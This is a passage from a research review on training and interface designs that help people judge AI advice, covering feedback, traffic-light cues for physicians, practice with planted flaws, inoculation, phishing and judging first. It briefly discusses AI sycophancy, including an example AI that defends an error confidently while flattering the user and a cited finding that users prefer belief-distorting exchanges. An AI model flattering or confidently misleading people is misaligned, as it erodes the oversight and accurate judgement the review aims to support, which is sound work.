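| Right after first disagreeing with the AI | 27% → 41% | 68% → 44% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

He and colleagues suggest that people who had underestimated themselves ended up feeling superior to the AI. That could explain why they took less of its good advice, but feeling superior should also have led them to keep their own correct answers more often, and they kept them much less often.

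Regression to the mean may explain more of the pattern. A person who happens to do unusually well on six questions is likely to have underestimated her score, and she will probably do worse on the next six whatever happens in between. The reverse is true of someone who does unusually badly, and the two groups did end up with similar accuracy. The evidence that self-assessment improved has the same weakness, because the analysis left out people whose first estimate was exactly right, who could only get worse. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects from those of the tutorial, so the study is weak evidence that the tutorial helped or harmed people's use of advice.

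### Feedback combined with payment

Shaw and Nave report a much larger benefit in *Thinking Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They study what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person uncritically adopts an AI's answer instead of reasoning for herself. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw says this happens partly because AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". However, the experiments didn't vary how confident the AI sounded.

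In one of them, 450 lay people solved reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. On most puzzles they could consult an AI, which the researchers had set up to be right on some and wrong on others. About half of the participants, chosen at random, earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learnt immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The table compares them with the control group. The rates for following advice cover only the puzzles on which people opened the chat, and d′ and c are calculated from those rates.

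| Outcome | Control | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −1.00 | −0.81 |
| Right when no AI was available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the available AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, and d′ rose by about 0.9, so they had not simply become more suspicious of all advice. But they still followed wrong advice more often than not, and they did 19 points worse when a wrong AI was available than when they had no AI.

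Calibration probably did not produce the gain. Participants who received payment and feedback also scored 22 points higher than the control group on the puzzle they solved without AI, probably because they tried harder. People who have worked out the answer themselves can see that the AI's is wrong, even if they misjudge their own accuracy in general. The treatment group's stated confidence also did not differ reliably from the control group's. Because everyone in the treatment group received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show how much feedback alone would have achieved.

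The distinction matters for professionals, who may already be trying hard, or may lack time rather than motivation. *How Incentives affect physicians’ AI-assisted Decision Making*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a planned experiment with 200 participants in four groups. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment received feedback until the last puzzle, so we don't know whether they would have stayed as discriminating once it stopped.

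### A traffic light for 72 physicians

The closest test with experts gave them information about the AI instead of feedback on past decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians, all already trained in using AI. Under the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, they had to be registered in Pakistan and have had at least 10 hours of that training, including practice in evaluating a model's output.

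Each physician diagnosed six written cases in a session of about 75 minutes and could open a panel containing a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial of 44 physicians, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Both groups could see the same recommendations, but physicians in the treatment group also saw two cues when they opened the panel. The first, at the top, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks. The second, below it, was an accuracy rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

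The language models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 supplied the ratings. The light was red if their average confidence in the recommendation was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green at 100%. If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 80% would average about 88% and turn the light red. Even with a green light, physicians saw a standard warning about relying on AI.

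Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which physicians had seen the cues. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016), so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The score mostly reflected the final diagnosis, which earned 18 points if it was the most accurate and 9 if it was reasonable. Every other item earned at most one point. The score measured how well physicians diagnosed the cases, which is what matters to patients, but it did not directly measure whether they noticed the AI's errors. A physician could reject a flawed recommendation and still fail to find the right disease.

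### Which cue worked, and on which cases?

The trial compared giving physicians both cues with giving them neither, so it can't show which cue helped. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it might have changed how readily a physician accepted recommendations overall, but it gave her no reason to doubt one more than another. Half of the recommendations in the trial contained errors, so any benchmark accuracy above 50% overstated how reliable they were.

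The traffic light varied from case to case, so it is more likely than the benchmark figure to have caused any improvement in discrimination. Researchers could test this by giving one group the benchmark figure, one the light, one both and one neither.

The overall score also can't show whether physicians did worse on the three cases with sound recommendations. The average gain of 7.6 points could mean that scores on those cases didn't change and scores on the flawed ones rose by about 15. It could also mean that the lights made physicians doubt good advice, so that scores on the sound cases fell by 5 points while scores on the flawed ones rose by about 20.

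Flawed recommendations should be much rarer in a hospital than in the trial. If 10% were flawed, the first of the two patterns would raise the average score by about 1.5 points, while the second would lower it by about 2.5. The registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* includes comparing the effects under different coloured lights. That would help tell the two patterns apart, but comparing sound cases with flawed ones would be more direct, because a sound recommendation can also get a red light.

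### When the traffic light is wrong

The three models may make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on similar sources, and a flawed recommendation could then get a reassuring light. GPT-5.1 also helped rate recommendations it had produced. In the trial, the researchers added the errors after GPT-5.1 had written the recommendations, so it was checking changes that weren't its own. In ordinary use it would be checking its own mistakes, and it may well rate those as sound. The light could therefore be less accurate in a clinic than it was in the trial.

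A wrong light could do more harm than no light. A physician who sees orange or green beside a flawed recommendation may take the light as further support and check the recommendation less carefully. A wrong red light could make her abandon a correct diagnosis. Ma and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, since people who had learnt to take the AI's confidence seriously made more errors when that confidence was misplaced. To measure the risk, researchers would have to deliberately show some physicians misleading lights on both sound and flawed recommendations.

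### A cue is not a trained skill

Physicians in the treatment group could see the traffic light whenever they consulted ChatGPT, so they may have learnt nothing that would help them without it. If the three models that set the light happened to turn it red for all three flawed recommendations and for none of the sound ones, even someone with no medical knowledge could have used it to tell which to reject.

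The trial used a single session and didn't test the two groups on new cases without the cues, so there is no way to know from it whether physicians learnt anything. It also kept the wording of the recommendations the same for both groups, so it can't show whether the light protects anyone against a confident or warm manner.

A hospital may not mind whether its physicians or a light distinguish correct AI answers from incorrect ones. An accurate light could be cheaper than a course and wouldn't rely on physicians' memory or effort. But the hospital would depend on the light's accuracy, and would have to recheck it whenever a supplier changed ChatGPT or one of the three models behind the ratings.

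## Does practice with deliberately flawed or manipulative output help?

Error-exposure training deliberately omits cues, such as a traffic-light warning, that show a physician which recommendations to doubt. Trainers mix flawed answers with sound ones, let her accept some of the flawed ones, and then show her what she missed. They hope she will catch the next flaw on her own.

### How the training works

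For example, an auditor who reviews AI summaries of company accounts might practice on ten summaries, most of them sound. Her trainers have changed a figure in one and left out a liability in another. When she asks about an error in a third, the AI defends it confidently and compliments her. She marks every summary as sound or flawed before anyone comments. The trainers then reveal the planted flaws, show her where in the accounts she could have found each one, and give her a new set.

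The auditor has to commit to a verdict before she hears the answer, because people who hear it first tend to believe they would have spotted the flaw. The trainers should also tell her which sound summaries she rejected, or she will learn that rejecting is always safe. The new set of summaries needs different flaws, since otherwise an auditor who remembered the old ones would look skilled. Planting flaws also makes it easier to give calibration feedback, which is often difficult because nobody knows the right answer. The trainers know which flaws they planted, but they still have to make sure that the other summaries are sound.

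Practice with deliberately manipulative output is a form of red-team training. A red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses, usually in a computer system or an AI model, but here in the evaluator's judgement.

Two theories predict that practice with deliberately flawed or manipulative output will help. One comes from research on automation, in which a single failure can sharply reduce an operator's trust. On this view, an evaluator who has fallen for a wrong answer will do more checking than an evaluator who has only heard that the AI makes mistakes. The other is inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccination. It holds that people resist persuasion better after they have met a weakened argument against their view and rebutted it. The weakened argument makes them realise that someone could attack their view, and the rebuttal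 prepares them for a stronger attack.

Lower trust gives the trainee a reason to check any answer, but it could also make her reject answers without checking. A rehearsed rebuttal should help her against a particular tactic without changing her view of plainly worded answers.

### Operators who had met failures in training

The best evidence for learning from failure comes from a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The operator monitors the system with an automated aid that raises an alarm when something breaks, names the fault and proposes a repair. She can check the diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but she has other tasks to do at the same time.

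Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this simulation with 24 people. Some saw the aid give false diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested a different kind of failure with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults. In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults before it missed one. It later missed another and finally gave a false diagnosis.

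| Error in the test | Only told that the aid might fail | Had met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Both groups had heard the same warning, so the first row compares being told about failures with experiencing them first-hand fairly cleanly, although there were only about ten people per group. The second row shows that after one failure on the job, the other group overlooked hardly more than the trained group did. The training mainly helped people avoid their first mistake, which matters a good deal if that mistake would harm a patient.

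The result in the third row is discouraging. Students who had learnt that the aid could miss a fault checked the system more often when no alarm was showing, but they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as the other students did. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover the possible failures of every function an aid performs.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) showed that exposure to false diagnoses can reduce this last kind of error. They randomly assigned 88 engineering students to groups, and half of the students saw a false diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave another false diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct ones until then (20.4%). The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure (5 or 20) made no significant difference. But both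 failures came in the same session, so the early one was closer to a recent reminder than to a training course.

Sauer and colleagues (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours with a diagnostic aid and tested them a week later. Depending on the group, the aid used in training was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults, or sometimes misdiagnosed them. In the test, people who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, the aid's misdiagnoses caused many more errors than its missed faults did. The groups also finished training with different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test.

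The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if it means that no training has removed the bias altogether, but the results of Reichenbach's team show that training can reduce errors. For an expert evaluator, false diagnoses are a closer comparison than missed alarms, because an AI usually errs by stating something wrong. An auditor who reads an AI summary faces both problems, since the AI may misstate one liability and omit another.

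### Checking without taking anything in

Checking more doesn't always help people notice errors. In an experiment reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), 18 people followed a false diagnosis from the same kind of aid, even though 11 of them had opened all the readings needed to show unambiguously that it was wrong. The researchers call this looking but not seeing. People who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right.

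A trainer who only records whether a radiologist opened the scan could therefore mistake a habit for a skill. Asking the radiologist what the scan shows and how that bears on the AI's answer would be better. Reichenbach and colleagues similarly stopped the simulation to question people about the readings. Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five did not seem to have properly taken in what they saw.

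None of these experiments involved experts or advice delivered in a persuasive manner. The researchers also counted the wrong diagnoses that people followed but not the correct ones they rejected, so the results don't measure how well people told the two apart. More checking probably helped them do so, because the readings in this simulation show whether a diagnosis is correct. Medical evidence is often inconclusive, and a physician who distrusts the AI but can't resolve her doubt may reject its answer.

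### Rehearsing rebuttals with a chatbot

Inoculation is closer to the problem of persuasive answers. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which people argue with a chatbot. Their 65 online participants each took four short lessons on health topics. At the start of each lesson, participants rated how certain they were of a true claim on a 15-point scale. Depending on the lesson, they then read about the topic, researched and wrote a rebuttal of a weak false argument, practised rebuttals with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, or did nothing. They rated their certainty again, read a convincing five-paragraph attack on the claim, with misused citations, and gave a final rating.

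After the researchers adjusted for people's initial susceptibility, the chatbot lesson left people more resistant to the attack than reading or writing did. Szabó and colleagues describe this advantage as nuanced. Everyone took all four lessons, so what they learnt in one may have helped them in later ones, which would make the methods look more alike than they are. The attack also followed immediately, and studies of inoculation often find that resistance grows after a delay before it fades.

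The result's implications for evaluators are less clear. Every attack was false and every participant was supposed to believe the truth at the start, so a participant could succeed by refusing to change her mind. Someone who had learnt to ignore all persuasive writing would have done equally well. An expert evaluator sometimes has to let a well-argued answer overturn her first opinion, and the experiment did not test this. The participants were also lay people, and the persuasion came from a written text.

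### A proposal to inoculate people against AI's distortions

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes using the same principle against an AI's habits, including sycophantic agreement and an authoritative tone. He expects learners to be impressed by AI at first, then to suffer the consequences of an AI failure, and eventually to learn which answers to accept, verify or pass to a human expert. He argues that instruction can't replace experiencing such a failure, because a student who has only heard about invented citations is less resistant than one who has relied on them.

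Practice with deliberately flawed output is worth taking seriously partly because a sycophantic answer seldom feels like a failure. Komissarov cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which users gave higher ratings to exchanges with more potential to distort their beliefs or decisions. If people enjoy the answers that mislead them, they won't learn much from ordinary experience unless somebody tells them afterwards that the pleasant answer was wrong.

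No controlled trial has tested the proposal, as Komissarov acknowledges. He offers only informal observations from his own courses, where students became more selective over time, but students may do that in any course as they get used to a tool. He also cites the Bad News Game as evidence that active practice builds resistance. However, when Graham and colleagues included enough true items in their test, they found that players of that game had only become more reluctant to believe any item, true or false.

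He recognises that his aim differs from McGuire's. Classical inoculation protects beliefs people already hold, but AI users need to judge answers to questions on which they may have no view yet. This makes it harder to predict success from sixty years of persuasion research, which mostly measured whether people kept their original opinion.

### Simulated phishing in a hospital

Many employers already mix simulated phishing emails into their employees' daily work. These emails imitate a criminal's attempt to make the reader click a link or give away a password. Anyone who clicks sees a page explaining the mistake.

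In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, including doctors and nurses, over eight months and ten simulated phishing emails. Employees who clicked were randomly assigned to see either one of four kinds of training or only an error message. Training lowered the average failure rate by about 2 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, with click rates ranging from 1% to 2% for some emails to more than 30% for others. Without the untrained group, a drop in clicks caused by easier emails late in the study could have been mistaken for an effect of training.

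Employees received little training, which partly explains the disappointing result. Typically about 10% clicked on a given email and the rest got no training that month, although more than 56% clicked at least once during the study. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. Among people who finished the material, those who had worked through questions and answers were 19% less likely to click on a later email, whereas completing static pages was associated with worse results. Ho and colleagues warn that people who finish an exercise may already have been more careful.

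Results from other workplaces are hardly more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training could make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) covers 4,554 employees and three simulated emails. According to Ho's team, trained employees in that study did slightly better than before, but no better than those who had only been emailed a warning about the consequences of failing again. The study also suggested that the training may cause overconfidence.

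*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examines how falling for one simulated phishing email affects the response to the next, using records of 19,341 university employees and 17 campaigns. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. The researchers estimate that clicking, together with the lesson that followed it, raised the chance of clicking again by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

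Repeat clicking was more common when the next email used similar cues, even though the lesson should help most there. Pages that pointed out the email's giveaway signs made repetition slightly more likely. Pages that explained the emotional appeal or urged people to report suspicious messages largely removed it. People who engaged with the lesson also repeated the mistake more than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues think this may be because a mistake without consequences emboldens people, but these differences were not randomly assigned, so the explanation is only a possibility.

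An employee who receives a phishing email is usually trying to do something else, whereas checking is an evaluator's job. A scheduled session in which everyone practises, whether or not they have failed a test, should therefore work better than a web page that most people close. But the phishing trials, like the spacecraft simulation, don't measure whether people also reject legitimate material. An employee who stopped opening any links would have a perfect record but might miss a message from a patient.

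### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airport screeners look for an even rarer target and may X-ray hand luggage for years without seeing a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software shows her that the weapon was artificial.

Rarity itself makes people miss things. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later attributed such misses mainly to a shift in the threshold for reporting a find. People who seldom find anything become readier to say that nothing is there, but no worse at telling a tool from its surroundings.

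If so, planted weapons could help a screener who learns nothing new about weapons, because they keep her expecting one. The same may be true of planted flaws in AI output. Suppose 50 of an AI's 1,000 answers are flawed and an evaluator has a d′ of 1.5. She would make the fewest total mistakes by accepting answers very readily (a c of about −1.96). She would then reject about 3 sound answers and accept 44 of the 50 flawed ones. If practice on sets that are half flawed moved her c to zero, she would accept 11 flawed answers and reject about 215 sound ones.

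The evaluator is no better at telling flawed answers from sound ones, but the change is worthwhile if accepting a flawed answer does more than about 6.4 times the harm of rejecting a sound one. That is surely true at an airport, where checking a bag again takes little time. In a hospital, whether the change is worthwhile depends on whether a colleague rereads the rejected drafts. Rereading takes staff time, but without it physicians lose 212 more sound answers, some of which would have corrected their own mistakes.

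Planting flaws in live clinical work also carries a risk that training doesn't, because a physician who misses a flaw may act on it. The software therefore has to reveal and remove the flaw as soon as she gives her verdict. She may also come to assume that any strange result is another test.

### The trainers' flaws and the AI's own

A trainee may learn to spot the errors her trainers insert instead of the mistakes an AI makes. If they always alter a dose or a date, she will learn to check doses and dates. If a person inserts errors into fluent text, the edited sentence may read slightly differently from the rest, and she can find it without knowing any medicine. Manipulative practice material has a similar problem if only the flawed answers flatter her, because she can then get full marks by rejecting flattery.

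Trainers can reduce these risks by collecting errors that the AI has actually made, and by making some sound answers as confident and warm as the flawed ones. They can also reserve one type of flaw for the test. If trainees improve on the practised flaws but not on the new type, they have learnt only a list of flaws. Such a list can still be useful while the AI keeps making those errors, as with the distinguishing findings that Mamede and colleagues taught residents.

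### Red-team training for professionals

None of the experiments above trained physicians, auditors or raters on flawed AI answers. Randazzo and colleagues recommended teaching consultants to recognise an AI's persuasive tactics but didn't test this, and Komissarov knew of no earlier attempt to apply inoculation theory to AI's distortions. Red-team training for people who check AI output therefore appears to have been recommended but not tested in a controlled trial. The closest to such a trial is the two-hour workshop by Clerc and colleagues, in which pupils practised judging a chatbot's answers, but it didn't involve experts or random assignment.

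Much of the material for a trial already exists. In the two trials with physicians in Pakistan, the researchers planted errors in the AI's recommendations, but only to test the physicians. Researchers could show a randomly chosen half of such a group the planted errors and how to find them, then give everyone new cases with a mix of sound and flawed advice.

The other half should spend the same time on the same cases, with feedback on the correct diagnosis but no AI advice. Otherwise the trained physicians might do better only because they had learnt more medicine. If half of the new recommendations are written in a confident or flattering tone and half in a plain one, the trial would also show whether practice makes physicians less swayed by tone or only makes them check more.

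## Does judging first, before seeing the AI's answer, help?

In the judgement-first procedure, the evaluator enters her own answer before seeing the AI's, and can then keep or change it. Software can enforce this by hiding the AI's answer until she has entered hers. The procedure changes only the order of events, whereas practice with flawed output is meant to teach her a skill she can use elsewhere.

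### What a recorded answer might do

Judging first is mainly meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first number or answer a person sees influences their later judgement. A radiologist who reads "clearly benign" before she looks at a lesion may search for signs that it is benign and stop when she finds some. If she looks first, the AI's answer can't influence her search, however confident or warm it sounds.

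Recording her own answer first also lets an evaluator see every conflict with the AI's answer and spend more time on it. If she starts with the AI's answer, she may accept it without discovering that she would have said something else.

An evaluator who judges first also has her own answer to defend. That may help her resist a confident tone when she is right, but it may also make her cling to a wrong answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though reversing improved the results.

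Judging first keeps the AI's tone from influencing only the evaluator's initial answer. She makes her final decision after reading the AI's answer, so its tone can still influence that decision.

### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the AI's:

Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose an auditor expects a client to lose $2 million on unpaid invoices. The AI estimates $3 million, and she settles on $2.3 million. She moved $0.3 million across a $1 million gap, so her weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its figure.

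A low weight on the AI's answer isn't necessarily good. If her errors and the AI's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the AI's answer is the variance of her errors divided by the sum of the two variances. That gives 0.5 if they are equally accurate. If the AI's typical error is half the size of hers, it gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so an auditor who uses a weight of 0.3 loses much of the benefit of the AI's answer.

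Weight of advice is a good measure for studying framing. Researchers could present the same estimates, some sound and some flawed, in both confident and plain wording, and compare the weights.

The measure is undefined when a person's initial answer equals the AI's advice. Researchers also can't calculate it for people who saw the AI's answer first, so they can't use it to tell which order is better. On yes-or-no questions, researchers instead count how often people switch when the AI disagrees with them.

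### Three designs that force people to think

Teaching medical students to use cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce their errors, perhaps because the students had to remember to use them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) brought the idea into research on AI advice by building the forcing into the software.

In one experiment, 199 online workers saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

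Some versions of the software showed the AI's suggestion immediately. Three others used a forcing design:

- People answered first, and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the software claimed to be processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table combines the three forcing designs and shows how people did at choosing the ingredient to remove.

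| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Across all meals, it brought no detectable gain, because people followed correct suggestions less often. The table implies that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with forcing. On these figures, forcing raises d′ from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 and moves c from about −0.5 to −0.2. Forcing may therefore have made people slightly better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, as well as more reluctant to accept any suggestion.

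The three designs didn't differ detectably, so the experiment can't show that recording an answer matters. People who had to wait 30 seconds may have gained as much just by looking at the meal longer. The participants were lay people, and the AI's manner was the same throughout.

### Who disliked forcing, and who gained from it

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the software again, but these two differences could be due to chance.

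Buçinca and colleagues stress a different result, that people who liked and trusted the software less performed better when its suggestions were wrong. They see a trade-off between protecting people from wrong suggestions and giving them software they like. But people may also have liked the software less because they caught its mistakes. Either way, a hospital can't rely on its physicians' ratings to choose the safest design.

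The researchers also measured participants' need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and split them into two groups at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct swaps from 2% to 11% in the higher group and from 3% to 6% in the lower group, though the second increase could be due to chance. The claim that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think is based on these results.

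But the gap almost disappears for the simpler task of choosing which ingredient to remove. Correct choices rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. Forcing seems to have helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, but only the first group reliably found the best replacement.

### Right until the wrong answer appears

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, isolated the effect of the order of judgement. They asked 150 lay people in Spain to judge how likely three defendants were to be guilty, based on witness statements. A fictitious AI gave a verdict on each case, and its verdict on the last case contradicted the statements. They randomly assigned participants to give their own judgement either before or after seeing the AI's verdict and confirming or changing it.

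On the last case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's verdict. That gap is weak evidence for judging first, because the first group had not yet seen the AI's mistake. Once they saw it and had to confirm or change their answer, only 43% were right. In the other group, 34% were right at the same step, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

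Recording an answer therefore did little to protect these people once the AI contradicted it. Only 25 of the 150 adopted the AI's verdict in either group, but many apparently switched to the "medium" option, which counted as wrong. An evaluator may similarly soften a correct diagnosis to "possible" because the AI disagrees.

Seeing the AI's verdict first also helped when the verdict was right. On the two cases with correct AI verdicts, 63% of people who had seen the verdicts judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not. Agudo and colleagues did not vary how the AI expressed its verdict, so the experiment tested the influence of the answer but not of its tone.

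### Veterinary radiologists

Professionals might hold on to a correct answer better. Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. Each examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of heart or lung disease. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's and could then revise them. The researchers balanced the two groups for experience.

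Radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for those who saw its answers from the start. Both figures are high mainly because most findings were absent from most dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, 65% of those who judged first also reported it, compared with 71% of the others. The difference came mostly from non-urgent findings. For critical findings, the figures were 65% and 67%, perhaps because radiologists looked more carefully when an animal's life was at stake.

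The findings on which radiologists seldom disagree are the best test of whether judging first improved discrimination, because the correct answer is most reliable there. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Procedure | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's findings shown from the start | 96% | 38% | 2.06 | −0.72 |
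| Judgement first | 94% | 34% | 1.97 | −0.57 |

Judging first made the radiologists a little less ready to accept the AI's findings but no better at telling which were right. With so few radiologists, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Across all findings, accuracy was 90% for those who judged first, 91% for the others, and 94% for the AI alone.

Those who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, and only 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Based on the accuracy figures, the AI appears to have been right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, so they probably rejected more good advice than bad. But some of the refusals may have been reasonable, because correctness was judged by a majority vote of other radiologists, and the researchers had chosen X-rays on which those radiologists often disagreed.

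The radiologists who judged first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. If a hospital adopts the procedure to reveal these disagreements, it may need a rule for handling them.

### Seeing the advice only after a disagreement

Another version of the procedure hides the AI's answer unless it conflicts with the evaluator's. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 lay people who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Everyone judged one set of pairs without AI, one with the AI's answer beside the photographs, and one in which the AI's answer appeared only if it conflicted with the answer they had already given.

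People were more accurate with AI advice than without it, whether the advice was immediate or delayed. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the two (about 92.3% with immediate advice and 93.2% with delayed advice). When the AI contradicted them, people kept 84% of their correct answers, but they also kept 41% of their wrong ones. They felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then also reject more good advice.

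That conclusion fits the cases in which people saw the advice, but the result reverses if we count every decision. People ended up with the AI's wrong answer on about 38% of the pairs it got wrong when advice was delayed, compared with 28% when it was immediate. With delayed advice, they also missed fewer of the AI's right answers. Discrimination was about the same (a d′ of 2.03 for delayed advice and 2.13 for immediate advice).

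The extra errors came from pairs on which the person and the AI made the same mistake. When their answers matched, the software showed nothing and the person moved on. Someone who sees the AI's wrong answer beside the photographs has a chance to question it. Each set contained only three pairs that the AI got wrong, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but the problem applies to any procedure that checks only disagreements.

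The same team ran two more experiments. In one, people could ask for the AI's answer. They did so on 27% of the face pairs, and then followed it more often than people who always saw it. In the other, people always saw the AI's answer but could ask how similar it rated the two faces. Those who asked followed the AI less, apparently because they already doubted it. Neither option improved overall accuracy. Letting people choose when to see the AI's answer is therefore weak protection against a confident one, because they tend to ask when they are unsure and ready to be persuaded.

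### Where to look and whom to believe

An example shows how useful it is for evaluators to see where they disagree with an AI. Suppose an evaluator answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, while an AI gets 85 right, and their errors are independent. Both would be right on 68 questions and both wrong on 3. They would disagree on the other 29, with the evaluator right on 12 and the AI right on 17.

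They therefore disagree on 29 questions, and the AI is right on 17 of those, or 59%. When they agree, their shared answer is right 96% of the time. The evaluator knows where most of the errors are, but has little indication of who made them. The table shows how her final score depends on what she does next.

| What she does when they disagree | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 80 |
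| Tosses a coin | 82.5 |
| Switches as often as people in the ten datasets | 83.4 |
| Always takes the AI's answer | 85 |
| Lets a second, equally accurate evaluator decide independently | 91.2 |
| Always picks the right answer | 97 |

The third row uses the switching rates from the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed (34% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong). An evaluator who switched at these rates would score below the AI alone. Telling her to accept more advice would help only a little, because even with the best possible threshold, her discrimination (a d′ of about 0.43) would let her get about 86 right.

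To do much better, she needs new evidence about the disputed questions. She might reopen the scan or look for a test result that would distinguish between the two diagnoses. The procedure saves her from doing this for all 100 questions, which helps if her time is short.

In practice, cases that are hard for people are often hard for AIs too. In the face-matching experiment, people working alone were wrong on 11% of the pairs that the AI got right and on 26% of those it got wrong. This makes agreement less reassuring than in the example, because more of the errors are in cases where the person and the AI agree, which nobody checks again.

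### Letting a second person decide

Berger and colleagues studied the option in the fifth row of the table, in which a person and an AI judge a case independently and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

This is not evidence that judging first helps, because in at least two of the datasets the people receiving ordinary advice had also answered before they saw it. The difference was that a second person settled the disagreements. That person had no earlier answer to defend and agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right, about twice as often as people who had to change their own minds.

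The second person rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers in a dispute, compared with 80% for people defending their own answers. The method still raised the average score because the AI was right on 77% of all cases, but it could be the wrong choice for an evaluator whose job is to catch rare errors.

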